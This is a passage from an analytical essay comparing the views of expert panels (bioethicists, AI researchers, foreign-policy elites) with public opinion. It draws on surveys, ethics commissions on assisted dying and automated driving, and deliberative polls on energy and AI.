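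The bioethicists surveyed differed markedly from the American public. Kusterbeck, reporting on the survey for a medical publisher, writes that 81 percent were white and 61 percent had a parent with a degree beyond college. Eighty-seven percent described themselves as liberal and 4.5 percent as conservative. Among all Americans, 25 percent call themselves liberal and 36 percent conservative, according to figures from the paper quoted by Cranston (2024) in *At the Table or On the Menu*, a critique for a Christian medical association.

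A commission of 13 drawn at random from these bioethicists would have a 55 percent chance of having no conservative member (0.955¹³), compared with about 0.3 percent for one drawn from the whole adult population. Presidents, evidently including Bush, don't choose members at random.

The survey did not sample the public, so Pierson and colleagues compared the bioethicists' answers with existing polls where they could. The questions therefore rarely match exactly. The table uses those comparisons and some closely related polls.

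| Issue | US bioethicists | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 87% say it is permissible | 54% say it is morally acceptable |
| When personhood begins | Over two thirds say at viability or later | 56% say a fetus is a person from conception |
| Payment for organs | 15% say it is permissible | 57% would support paying kidney donors |
| Doctors helping patients to end their lives | 59% say it is permissible | 53% to 63% have no moral objection |
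| Saving lives at different ages | 63% say all ages matter equally | Most would put younger patients first |
| Treating teenagers without telling their parents | About two thirds would allow it for a 14-year-old with opioid addiction | Most support confidential care in general, but fewer do for drug treatment |

### How large the gaps are

The abortion gap is large in every poll, but its size depends on the question. The 54 percent in the table comes from Gallup's 2024 poll, which asked whether abortion was, in general, morally acceptable or morally wrong. Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, uses a poll with more answer options, in which 7 percent of the public found abortion always acceptable and 24 percent found it acceptable in most cases. The gap is 33 points using Gallup's figure and 56 points using the combined 31 percent from Gregg's poll. The bioethicists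 also had more than two options, and 41 percent of them chose the most permissive one.

Public opinion can also change after experts' answers have been recorded. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 49 percent of respondents called abortion morally acceptable in May 2026.

Bioethicists and the American public give nearly opposite answers about when personhood begins. In their podcast episode *Emily Largent and Govind Persad*, Pierson and Gibert note that over two thirds of the bioethicists placed it at or after viability, when a fetus could survive outside the womb. In a Pew Research Center (2022) survey, 56 percent of American adults said the statement "human life begins at conception, so a fetus is a person with ..." described their views at least somewhat well. But 72 percent said the same of a statement that the decision to have an abortion should belong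 solely to the pregnant woman, and a third of adults agreed with both. A commission that knew only the public's view of personhood would therefore overestimate how many people disagreed with it about who should make that decision.

Bioethicists are stricter than the public on payment for organs, which reverses the usual pattern. The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Paying for Kidneys?* by Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019). They described kidney donation to 2,666 US residents, then randomly assigned each person one of eight schemes for paying donors. The schemes differed in the form of payment (cash, or benefits such as tax credits), the amount ($30,000 or $100,000) and the payer (a public agency or the patient receiving the kidney). Respondents said whether they would prefer their scheme to the current ban on payment, under several assumptions about how many more transplants it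 would produce.

This design largely separates values from forecasts, because nobody has to guess how many kidneys the payments would bring in. On average, 57 percent supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70 percent did if it met all the demand. Forty-six percent were in favour however many transplants resulted and 21 percent were always against, so a better forecast wouldn't have changed most people's answers. Only about 18 percent switched from opposing payment to supporting it as the number of transplants rose.

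Support was about 15 points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did. With no gain in transplants, and assuming equal numbers of people saw each version, about 50 percent supported payment by patients and 65 percent supported payment by an agency. Even payment by patients had more than three times the support that organ payment had among the bioethicists.

The comparison is still rough, because the bioethicists' question didn't name a payer. Some may have pictured a rich patient buying a kidney from a poor stranger, the sort of unfairness that also worried the public. Elias and colleagues also recruited their respondents online, though they matched them to the population on sex, age, race and education. But a gap of 35 points or more is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

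On assisted dying, it isn't clear that there is a gap at all. In May 2024 Gallup asked about it in three ways in the same poll:

- Seventy-one percent would let doctors end an incurable patient's life "by some painless means" if the patient and family asked.
- Sixty-six percent would let doctors help an incurable patient in severe pain to "commit suicide".
- Fifty-three percent called "doctor assisted suicide" morally acceptable.

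Random halves of the sample answered the two legal questions, and everyone answered the moral one. Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) found that 63 percent had no moral problem with patients choosing to end their lives with a doctor's help. On Gallup's moral question, the share answering "acceptable" had fallen to 49 percent by May 2026, with 45 percent answering "wrong", the Miami Herald reported. The bioethicists' 59 percent is higher than some of these figures and lower than others. Their question was also broader than Gallup's legal ones because it covered patients who request help, with no reference to incurable illness or pain.

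The result on age may partly reflect how the question was asked. The survey asked at which of several ages preventing a death was most important, and 63 percent of bioethicists said all were equally important. In the discussion under the online summary, one of the survey's authors suggested that some people had found it hard to choose between, for example, a one-year-old and a 25-year-old, and had picked "equally important" to mean "unsure". If asked directly whether age was irrelevant, many more might have said no.

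The survey's clearest question about technology concerned embryo selection, in which parents using fertility treatment choose which embryo to implant. Eighty-two percent of the bioethicists would allow selection against somewhat painful medical conditions, but only 22 percent would allow it for traits such as eye colour or height. The publics in Pew's gene editing survey made a similar distinction between treating disease and raising intelligence. The results aren't directly comparable, because choosing an embryo is different from altering one, but both groups seem to object to much the same thing. A commission of bioethicists might therefore represent the public better on designer babies than on questions about kidneys.

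### Bioethicists the survey missed

Several bioethicists complained that the survey had reached the wrong people. Staff who advise doctors and families on difficult cases do most of the ethics work in American hospitals, and few of them present at conferences. In *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* (2024), Schonfeld, then president of the society whose conference lists supplied much of the sample, cites an estimate of up to 32,000 such staff. She thinks their views may be more varied than academics' and possibly closer to the public's. She also says the analysis used 515 respondents, not 824. In another commentary, the physician Bernard Lo argues that leaving out people who work for religious hospitals and colleges probably made strong opposition to abortion, embryo selection and assisted dying look rarer than it is.

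These are good reasons not to treat the results as the views of all American bioethicists. They matter less for commissions, which tend to recruit prominent academics rather than hospital staff.

Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) offer a partial check with a different sample in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*. They surveyed authors, editors and board members of journals in bioethics and related fields, and 200 scholars replied. They didn't ask about nationality, but the journals included European ones and one devoted to developing countries.

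The two surveys broadly agree. In the second, international survey, 77.5 percent called medically induced abortion permissible, compared with 87 percent of the American bioethicists. In the international group, 73.5 percent accepted voluntary euthanasia, in which a doctor ends the patient's life. Among the American bioethicists, 59 percent accepted helping patients to end their own lives, which is usually less controversial. The international group may be more liberal on dying, or the questions' different wording may explain the gap.

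The second survey also covered topics on which Gallup has polled Americans. Only 13.5 percent of the scholars thought it wrong to use any animals in biomedical research, while 46 percent of Americans called medical testing on animals morally wrong in 2024. Among the scholars, 85.5 percent considered the death penalty impermissible, while 55 percent of Americans found it morally acceptable. Some of the scholars weren't American, so the gaps reflect nationality as well as profession. The death penalty also isn't a central topic in bioethics, so the large gap on it suggests that the scholars differ from the public in more than what they have read about medical dilemmas.

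The scholars' views differed sharply by religious belief. Of those who identified as theists, 60.5 percent disagreed that abortion was permissible, compared with 10 percent of those who identified as atheists. For voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75 percent and 3.7 percent. France's committee sets aside five of its 45 seats for spiritual and philosophical families, which probably brings in opinions that would otherwise be scarce, but those five members can't win a vote on their own.

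### A German commission and the Moral Machine

A few commissions have ruled on questions that researchers or pollsters also put to the public. Unlike the surveys of bioethicists, these cases involve actual panel members, but they are well known partly because the commissions and the public disagreed sharply. Commissions that agreed with their publics get little attention, so these cases can't be used to estimate the average gap between the two.

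In 2016 the German transport ministry appointed a 14-member ethics commission on automated driving, separate from the German Ethics Council. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge on the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, people from the car industry and a Catholic bishop. In June 2017 the commission published twenty rules, some of which covered unavoidable accidents in which the car's software can influence who is harmed.

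These rules require the car to accept harm to animals or property if that prevents injury to people. Programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, but nobody may offset one victim against another. The commission also prohibited distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition.

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website about crashes of this kind. Visitors saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose between two outcomes, such as killing an elderly pedestrian or a child. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared younger characters roughly three times out of four, 49 percentage points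 more often than older ones.

The German rules match the first of these preferences, partly allow the second and forbid the third. Awad and colleagues themselves noted the conflict over age, since a government that followed the commission would have to explain to its citizens why the car didn't favour children.

The respondents were volunteers, though, so the results are not a representative poll of any country. People found the site through news coverage and social media, and those who gave their details were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. Older people, who had the most to lose from a preference for the young, were underrepresented.

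The format also gave visitors no way to choose the commission's answer, that age should make no difference. Visitors who agreed with the commission still had to pick who would die, and could express indifference only by answering at random. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in a 2020 reply in *Nature* that most people, when given the option, said a car should treat the two sides equally. Much of the apparent gap over age may therefore come from the difference between asking whom a visitor would save and asking what rule a car should follow.

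The preference for the young was also weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries, including Japan and China, than in Europe and the Americas. If the preference is real and experts in every country adopted the German rule, they would differ from their publics in the same direction but by different amounts. That would contribute to both the shared gap *B* and the variation between countries *t*.

Germany wrote part of the commission's position into its road traffic law in 2021. Under the law, if an autonomous car can't avoid endangering one life or another, its software may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The commission's 14 members thus influenced a rule that applies to every German pedestrian, though most pedestrians had probably never heard of the commission.

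### Assisted dying in Denmark and France

The other two cases concern medical ethics rather than technology. They are useful because the public in both countries had favoured legal assisted dying for years, while the national ethics bodies reached opposite conclusions.

The Danish Council on Ethics has 17 members, nine chosen by a parliamentary committee and eight by ministers. In its opinion on assisted dying, published on 4 October 2023, 16 of the 17 recommended against legalisation. Danish polls had long found clear majorities in favour, and the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had said that summer that she supported it.

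The council's majority argued that a legal right to help in dying would change how society saw old, ill and disabled people, and that some would feel pressure to use it. They doubted that any law could prevent this. A Dane could accept the forecast that people would feel pressure and still want the law, because the majority's argument also depends on the value judgement that protecting those people matters more than helping others who want to die.

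A person answering a poll may also be judging a single case, such as a dying relative in pain, while the council was judging a law and its side effects. The 18-point spread between Gallup's three American questions shows how much such a difference can matter.

In 2013 a majority of France's committee also recommended keeping the ban on assisted suicide and euthanasia. But on 13 September 2022, in Opinion 139, the committee found that there was an ethical way to allow active assistance in dying under strict conditions. Eight members recorded reservations. The government then convened a citizens' convention of 184 people drawn by lot, who met from December 2022 to April 2023. About three quarters of those who voted were in favour of allowing assisted dying.

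French polls had shown higher support than that for years. The polling firm IFOP repeatedly asked whether the law should let doctors end, without suffering, the lives of people with unbearable and incurable illnesses who request it. More than nine in ten said yes, counting both those who answered "absolutely" and those who answered "in certain cases". The committee's position is essentially "in certain cases" too. The public was already in favour in 2013, so the gap narrowed mainly because the committee's position shifted. Its membership had changed in the meantime, so individual members may not have changed their minds.

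The Danish vote also shows how poorly surveys of bioethicists can predict a panel's vote. If the 17 members had been independent draws from a group like the American bioethicists, 59 percent of whom find assisted dying permissible, the chance of one or none being in favour would be less than one in 100,000. But members of a council aren't independent, since they talk to each other for months. The Danish members also weren't American, and a person can think assisted dying permissible in some cases while opposing a law that allows it.

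### Whether ethicists should mirror the public

People disagree partly about whether these gaps are a problem. Gregg argues that they usually aren't. He thinks bioethicists differ from the public because they have training in ethics and medicine, can be more objective, rely on research and know how to balance competing values. He would welcome agreement with a public that had learned the facts and heard the arguments, but he considers bioethics that follows public opinion for the sake of trust "poor bioethics".

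Polling on euthanasia gives this view some support. According to Gallup's trend tables, 36 percent of Americans in 1950 would have let doctors end the life of an incurable patient if the patient and family requested it. The figure was 53 percent in 1973 and 71 percent in 2024. A commission that followed the majority would have had to reverse its advice between 1950 and 1973, even without a new argument.

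The German driving rules best support Gregg's argument, since copying the Moral Machine's results would have been a mistake. The commission ignored age because an older person's life is worth no less than a younger person's, and most people seem to accept that rule when a survey includes it as an option.

Two national bodies reached opposite conclusions on assisted dying within thirteen months of each other, although both had trained members and access to much the same research. Differences between the countries, such as in care for the dying, might justify some of the disagreement. Otherwise, either at least one body was wrong despite its expertise, or expertise cannot answer the question.

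Gregg's claim about objectivity is also weak because 87 percent of the bioethicists surveyed are liberal. He himself expects bioethicists to advocate "progressive stances" on matters such as reproductive rights. The National Catholic Bioethics Center agrees with him that popularity doesn't make an act right, but it worries that the media and educational institutions are pushing the public in a liberal direction. Gregg and the Center can both reject opinion polls as a moral guide and still give a government contradictory advice, so the fact that majorities can be wrong doesn't settle which experts a government should appoint.

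Critics of Gregg's position can draw on doubts within the profession. Haavi Morreim, in another commentary on the survey, notes that bioethicists have long debated whether they can claim a more correct view of right and wrong than the public. Emily Largent, who co-wrote the survey, told Pierson and Gibert that bioethicists often aren't trying to reach an objective truth, so the difference between their views and the public's doesn't in itself worry her. She is more concerned when they advise on patients' care or on policy, where people may see experts as acting illegitimately if they promote values that most of the public doesn't hold.

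Largent's distinction applies well to commissions. A philosopher who defends an unpopular view of kidney sales in a journal doesn't impose it on anyone, but a commission has a government's authority behind it, and its conclusions can become binding, as they did in the German road traffic law.

This doesn't mean a commission should copy the public. Govind Persad, a co-author of the survey, pointed out in the same conversation that about 10 percent of Americans tell pollsters the earth is flat, and nobody would want the same share of bioethicists to think so. His example is about a fact, and he conceded that it is much harder to decide which moral views a profession may reasonably leave out.

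A commission that wanted to reflect Americans' views on assisted dying would first have to choose which of Gallup's questions to use as the measure of those views. Pew's questions on gene editing present the same practical difficulty.

Metselaar, Inguaggiato and Racine (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public*, argue for a middle position in which patients, clinicians and citizens help define the problem and work towards an answer, with particular attention to groups that have few members in bioethics. They think bioethicists should do more than inform the public of their conclusions, but shouldn't merely pass on public opinion, since ethics is a form of inquiry that can question habits and beliefs.

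A national commission could adopt a modest version of this by reporting what the public thinks and explaining where and why it disagrees. On organ payment, for example, it could acknowledge that about half of Americans would accept payment even if the patients themselves were paying, and then say whether it objects to payment itself or to the risk that only rich patients would get kidneys. If its objection is to that risk, payment by a public agency might satisfy both sides.

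France came closest to this approach. Its committee published its dissenters' reservations and called for a national debate, and the citizens' convention gave ministers a public judgement to compare with the experts'. Germany's commission finished before the Moral Machine results came out, so it couldn't have responded to them, but it could have asked a random sample of Germans whether cars should take age into account. Such a survey would have been cheap and would probably have shown more agreement than the website did.

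The Danish council explained why it rejected the legalisation that most Danes told pollsters they wanted, so supporters know which arguments they have to answer. If most supporters consider those arguments and still want legalisation, the middle position doesn't settle whether their view or the council's should prevail.

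## Whether the gap comes from background or from expertise

Many of the American bioethicists surveyed may have held their unusual views before they studied any ethics, since 87 percent were liberal and 61 percent had a parent with a degree beyond college. Gregg instead attributes bioethicists' views to their training.

How to narrow the gap between experts and the public depends on its cause. If experts differ because of their sex, class, education or religion, the gap is a *composition effect*, and selectors can reduce it by recruiting a wider range of people. If experts differ because of what they know, informing the public should narrow it. Neither remedy would do much if the cause is professional interest. An AI researcher whose salary and reputation depend on AI has a reason to think well of it, whatever her background, and teaching members of the public about AI wouldn't give them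 the same reason.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

To estimate a composition effect, researchers sort experts and the public into the same groups, such as men and women, and compare like with like. For each group *j*, let *c*ⱼ be its share of the experts and *d*ⱼ its share of the public. Let *X*ⱼ be the average answer of the experts in that group and *Y*ⱼ the average answer of the public in it. Then

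gap = Σ *c*ⱼ*X*ⱼ − Σ *d*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ = Σ (*c*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ)*X*ⱼ + Σ *d*ⱼ(*X*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ).

The first sum on the right is the composition part, the amount by which the experts' average would fall if they had the same mix of groups as the public. The second sum is the remainder, the average difference between experts and members of the public who belong to the same group.

In an invented example, a country is considering delivery drones. Half of its people live in cities, compared with 90 percent of its drone experts.

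| In favour of drones | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| City | 70% | 60% |
| Countryside | 50% | 30% |
| Overall | 68% | 45% |

The gap between the experts and the public is 23 points. If half of the experts lived in the countryside, 60 percent of them would be in favour, so where the experts live accounts for 8 points of the gap and leaves 15 unexplained.

Giving the public the experts' mix is equally legitimate. If 90 percent of the public lived in cities, 57 percent would be in favour, so composition accounts for 12 points of the gap and leaves 11. The two calculations give different answers because living in a city makes more difference to the public's views than to the experts'. The first calculation matters more to a selector, since she can change who sits on the panel but not where the public lives.

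### AI experts by sex, age and race

Pew Research Center published separate results for male and female AI experts, so the same calculation is possible with real figures. Of the experts who replied, 74 percent were men and 21 percent were women. The table shows what the experts' overall answers would have been with equal numbers of men and women.

| Answer | Experts | Experts, if half were women | Public | Share of the gap that remains |
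|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 56% | 49.5% | 17% | 83% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 41.5% | 11% | 85% |
| Will one day trust AI with important decisions | 51% | 44% | 13% | 82% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm you | 76% | 72.5% | 24% | 93% |

Recruiting equal numbers of men and women would therefore close less than a fifth of each gap. Even on a panel of only women like those who replied, 36 percent would be optimistic about AI's effect on the country, compared with 17 percent of the public.

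Age makes even less difference. Among experts, 57 percent of those under 30 and 54 percent of those aged 45 or over expected a positive effect.

Race may matter somewhat more than gender. Half of the experts were Asian, and 31 percent of English-speaking Asian adults in Pew's public sample expected a positive effect, compared with 15 percent of white adults. A public with the experts' racial mix would be about 24 percent positive instead of 17, and one with their mix of men and women would be about 20 percent positive. Added together, the two effects explain roughly 10 points of the 39-point gap.

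The biggest difference in background is education, since 86 percent of the experts had postgraduate education. Pew's tables for these questions don't split the public by education, so the remaining gap still includes any effect of education. That effect would have to be very large to explain the whole remaining gap, because no group of the public in the table on AI's effect on the country was more than 31 percent positive.

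The experts' answers also indicate that learning about AI doesn't lead everyone to the same view of it. Men and women who present at the same conferences presumably know about equally much about AI, but they were 27 points apart on its effect on the country. Among the public, the gap between men and women was only 10 points. Some of the experts' gap could come from men and women working in different branches of the field.

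### What the remainder contains

The remainder can't be attributed to expertise alone, because it includes the effects of everything the researchers didn't measure. People who were excited about AI at eighteen were probably more likely to study it. They would view it more favourably than the public even if they had learned nothing since, and informing the public wouldn't close that part of the gap.

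Differences in political and religious values can also be mistaken for effects of expertise. In the international survey of bioethics scholars, theists were far more likely than atheists to oppose abortion, although both groups worked in the same field. A researcher who compared bioethicists with the public without asking about religion could attribute part of the gap to studying ethics when it came from religious belief. Adjusting for education can cause the opposite mistake. Experts acquire much of their knowledge while earning their degrees, so the adjustment counts some of the effect of that knowledge as background.

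In Russia, part of the gap that background doesn't explain seems to come from people's jobs. In *Staring at the West through Kremlin-tinted glasses*, Buckley and Tucker (2019) used surveys of ordinary Russians to estimate how attitudes to the United States, the European Union and Ukraine varied with sex, age, generation, higher education and internet use, then used these estimates to predict the attitudes of Russian elites. If background alone explained attitudes, the predictions should have been about as accurate for elites as for anyone else.

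Buckley and Tucker expected that pressure to follow the Kremlin would make the predictions worse for officials and military officers than for elites in fields such as business, the media and science. They also expected larger errors after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The results fit this explanation better than the one based on background, although five traits capture little of anyone's background, and the elite and public surveys worded their questions differently. Still, the study shows why a selector should ask who employs a candidate and who nominated her, because a scientist who owes her seat to a ministry could feel a milder version of the same pressure.

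### Elites and the public in foreign policy

The largest body of research on whether background explains such gaps is about foreign policy. It covers elites in general, and much of it comes from the United States.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer analysed 12 waves of American surveys from 1975 to 2018, in which foreign policy elites and the public answered the same questions. The data include 1,504 matched questions, with answers from 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the public, according to Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (2022).

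Kertzer correlated elites' and the public's answers across the questions in each wave. The correlation ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. He concluded that many gaps in attitudes come from basic differences in the groups' composition rather than from elites' expertise in the subject.

This is good evidence that background matters, but a correlation can miss a consistent gap between the groups. If elites were 20 points more favourable than the public on every question, the correlation would be a perfect 1. In the German AI survey, for example, experts' and the public's ratings of how good or bad each development would be were strongly correlated, but the experts' average was 16 points higher. Kertzer's correlations show that elites and demographically similar citizens tend to favour the same policies over others, but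 not that they favour them equally.

### Similar responses and different starting views

Kertzer also collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. In each experiment, researchers gave some people a *treatment*, such as a newspaper opinion piece, and compared their answers with those of people who didn't get it. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' answers.

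Kertzer compared the effects of 162 treatments on elites and on the public. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for 39 treatments, and for 19 (11.7 percent) after he corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, about eight of the 162 comparisons would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if both groups always responded identically.

Kertzer's experiments test whether elites reason and react differently from other people, not whether they want the same things, so that result doesn't show that elites and the public agree. Suppose news of a fatal crash reduces support for self-driving cars from 80 to 70 percent among engineers and from 40 to 30 percent among the public. The treatment effect is 10 points in both groups, but they are still 40 points apart.

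Guntermann and Lenz checked the experimental finding by dropping 23 treatments that were placebos, concerned non-political outcomes or only tested whether people had noticed a treatment, and by combining nearly identical treatments. The share of differences that were significant rose to 23 percent (21 of 90). This was still a clear minority, so they judged that the finding held.

Guntermann and Lenz were more worried about how few treatments had worked. Only 28 had a detectable effect on the public and 30 on elites. When neither group responds to a treatment, the two look alike even if they differ. Among treatments that affected both groups, the effects differed significantly in 63 percent of cases. That figure is probably too high for treatments in general, because only large effects are significant in a small sample of elites, and some of those will be overestimates. They reasonably concluded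 that nobody can be confident that elites and the public respond alike until researchers have run more experiments with treatments that work.

Their check on attitudes was more favourable to Kertzer. They compared elites' and the public's answers in the control groups of experiments that went beyond foreign policy, and found a correlation of 0.87 without adjusting for background. As with Kertzer's correlations, elites' answers could still differ consistently from the public's in one direction.

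A later experiment, reported in Peez's *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, measured both starting views and responses. Between November 2022 and January 2023, it surveyed 253 staff in the US executive branch and 1,004 members of the public on whether the United States should increase its sanctions on Russia. Some people in each group, chosen at random, first learned that in a poll, 80 percent of the public supported an increase.

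| Support for more sanctions | Executive staff | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the poll | 68.0% | 54.8% | 13.2 points |
| With the poll | 76.3% | 70.4% | 5.9 points |

When Peez compared the staff with demographically similar members of the public, the gaps shrank, as Kertzer's work would suggest. Peez also concluded that the public responded much more to the poll than the staff did, but the evidence for that is weaker. If half of each group saw the poll, the standard error of the difference in response is about 6 points, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

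### From foreign policy to technology

Some respondents in the foreign policy surveys resemble members of expert panels. In the 2018 survey, 212 of the elites were academics and 181 worked at think tanks, according to Duck of Minerva's *Why Do Opinion Leaders Misjudge Public Attitudes* (2019). They have probably spent as long at universities as many IPCC authors, and most did not work for the government at the time. If long education and a comfortable income shift people's views on trade or alliances, they may well shift views on technology too.

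But a professor who studies sanctions has less to gain from more sanctions than an AI researcher has from wider use of AI. Scientists may also be more likely than foreign policy experts to have chosen their field out of enthusiasm for it. Both differences would make background a smaller part of the gap between experts and the public on technology than on foreign policy, and Pew's figures are consistent with that.

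A direct test would compare AI researchers with members of the public of the same sex, age, education and politics. Pew Research Center may already have much of the data. It weights its public sample by education and party, so it has that information for the adults who answered the same questions as the experts. If Americans with doctorates in history or chemistry were nearly as hopeful about AI as AI researchers, recruiting people without doctorates would be a promising way to narrow the gap. If they were as doubtful as the rest of the public, a panel would need more people from outside AI, whatever their education.

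### How well elites know what the public thinks

A panelist who differs from other people in her country could still represent them if she knew what they wanted, but people in similar positions often misjudge public opinion.

*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared foreign policy elites' beliefs about public opinion with the public's own answers to 24 questions. It used seven pairs of American surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, on subjects from security to trade and the environment. In a related experiment, elites also underestimated how much an international organisation's position would sway the public, and those who thought of the public as isolationist made the largest errors.

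In domestic politics, elites more often make the opposite mistake of thinking the public agrees with them. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, asked unelected elites such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists about ten policies. As Furnas explained on the Niskanen Center's podcast *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), those who strongly favoured a policy overestimated public support for it by about 12 percentage points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about as much. (Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on “The People Think What I Think”*, give the figure as about ten points.) The pattern was much the same in every occupation and in both parties.

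To explain why elites sometimes exaggerate agreement and sometimes disagreement, Kertzer and colleagues use a model from psychology:

estimate = *D* × own view + (1 − *D*) × stereotype + error.

*D* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar an expert thinks the public is to her. Suppose her support for AI tutors is 80 out of 100, her stereotype of the public's support is 20, and the true public average is 50. If she thinks the public is much like her (*D* = 0.8), she will estimate its support at 68. If she thinks it is very different (*D* = 0.2), she will estimate 32. At *D* = 0.5 she would estimate 50, which matches the true average only by coincidence.

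This makes it hard to correct an expert's report without a survey. Other panel members can't tell whether she is projecting her own views or relying on a stereotype, so they don't know whether to adjust her estimate up or down. Consulting more experts doesn't necessarily help. Furnas said that Democratic and Republican elites both overestimated support for a carbon tax and underestimated support for clean energy subsidies for low-income people. A climate panel that averaged their guesses would have kept both errors.

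Panel members may be especially prone to misjudging the public. Furnas suggested that elected politicians at least get calls, letters and visits from the public, though mostly from older and better-off people, whereas unelected elites rarely hear from the public unless they pay for a poll. Experts who work outside the country listed beside their name probably hear even less from its public. Both studies are American, but Kertzer and colleagues cite others that found politicians misjudging the public in other countries.

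Giving panel members good surveys of their publics might narrow the gap, since the poll in Peez's experiment raised executive staff's support for sanctions by 8 points. But experts may discount opinions they disagree with. Pereira and Öhberg's *The Expertise Curse* (2021) reports experiments in which Swedish politicians with more expertise in a policy area were more likely to dismiss appeals from voters who disagreed with them, whichever side the politicians took. In another experiment, described in a later version of the paper called *The Expertise Paradox*, making politicians feel like experts increased their confidence in themselves. Those politicians had to face voters again, so they had a reason to listen that panel members don't have.

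## Deliberative polls: do informed publics move towards experts?

Experts who differ from the public can argue that people would agree with them if they knew more. An ordinary opinion poll can't test this, because it records what people think with the information they already have. In 1988 the political scientist James Fishkin proposed the *deliberative poll*, in which ordinary people answer a survey, learn about the subject, discuss it and then answer the survey again. Governments and companies have since used it for questions about electricity, nuclear power and AI.

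### How a deliberative poll works

1. A polling firm surveys a random or otherwise representative sample of the population.
2. The organisers invite people from that sample to an event, which usually lasts a weekend.
3. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks the materials for balance.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator, or more recently a computer program, makes sure that everyone can speak.
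5. Each group agrees on questions, and experts who disagree with each other answer them in front of all the participants.
6. Participants answer the survey again.
7. A *control group* answers both surveys but doesn't attend the event.

Participants don't have to agree on anything. In a citizens' assembly, such as the French convention on assisted dying, they vote on joint recommendations.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. In 2023, Meta and Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford ran a forum on AI chatbots, in which participants rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal would let a chatbot use someone's past conversations to improve its service without telling them. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the American participants' average rating of this proposal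 fell by 0.97, from 5.11 to 4.15 (the figures are rounded). The control group's rating also fell, by 0.37, perhaps because of the news or because people think harder about a question the second time. The forum itself probably caused the remaining fall of 0.60.

Experts help check the briefings and answer participants' questions, but organisers don't normally ask them to fill in the survey, so a deliberative poll shows how the public's views changed but not what the experts think. None of the energy or AI polls described here seems to have put the same questions to a sample of experts, so the comparison with experts has to rely on rougher evidence.

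### What a gap after deliberation would mean

Suppose the gap between experts and the public has two parts. *V* comes from different values, and *I* comes from information that the public lacks. If an event supplies a share *q* of the missing information, then

change in opinion = *qI*

remaining gap = *V* + (1 − *q*)*I*.

If the event supplied all the relevant information (*q* = 1), the remaining gap would be *V* alone, the part due to values. Experts could then no longer argue that the public would agree with them if it understood the subject.

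In an invented example, 80 percent of experts and 40 percent of the public would accept AI tutors in schools, and public support rises to 55 percent after a deliberative poll. If the participants learned everything relevant, the remaining 25-point gap is due to values. If they learned only half of what was relevant, full information would have raised support by 30 points, to 70 percent, and values account for the remaining 10 points.

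A weekend probably doesn't teach people everything relevant. In November 2025 Meta and the Stanford lab held a forum on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) tested the American participants' knowledge before and after. The share who knew what it means for a language model to "hallucinate" rose from 38 to 55 percent, but the share who knew what kind of data these models use rose only from 12.0 to 13.4 percent.

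The formula also assumes that the experts have their facts right and that discussion doesn't change people's values. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, when a blind participant explains how AI glasses could help her, other participants may come to care more about that benefit, which is a change in their values rather than a correction of their ignorance.

### Energy polls in Texas, Japan and South Korea

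In the 1990s, Texas regulators required electric utilities to consult a scientific sample of customers who had been given a chance to become informed. Eight utilities held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998. In these polls, the average share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent, according to The Texas Tribune's *Book excerpt how public got behind TX wind power* (2013).

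The Houston utility's poll brought together more than 200 customers (EDF's *Clean Energy for the Energy Capital of the United States*). Support for using more renewable energy rose from 51 to 76 percent, and support for more energy efficiency programmes rose from 48 to 64 percent (UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources*, 1998).

*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reviewed the Texas polls for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Neither the utilities nor their regulators had expected the results. Like the foreign policy elites who misjudged American opinion, they apparently did not know what their public wanted, or at least what it would want once informed.

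That surprise is the closest thing to an expert benchmark in Texas, but it doesn't show what the planners themselves preferred. Participants may have moved towards energy analysts in one respect. At three of the utilities, most customers' first choice beforehand was renewable energy, but afterwards efficiency came first and renewables a close second. An analyst would probably point out that saving energy is often cheaper than generating it.

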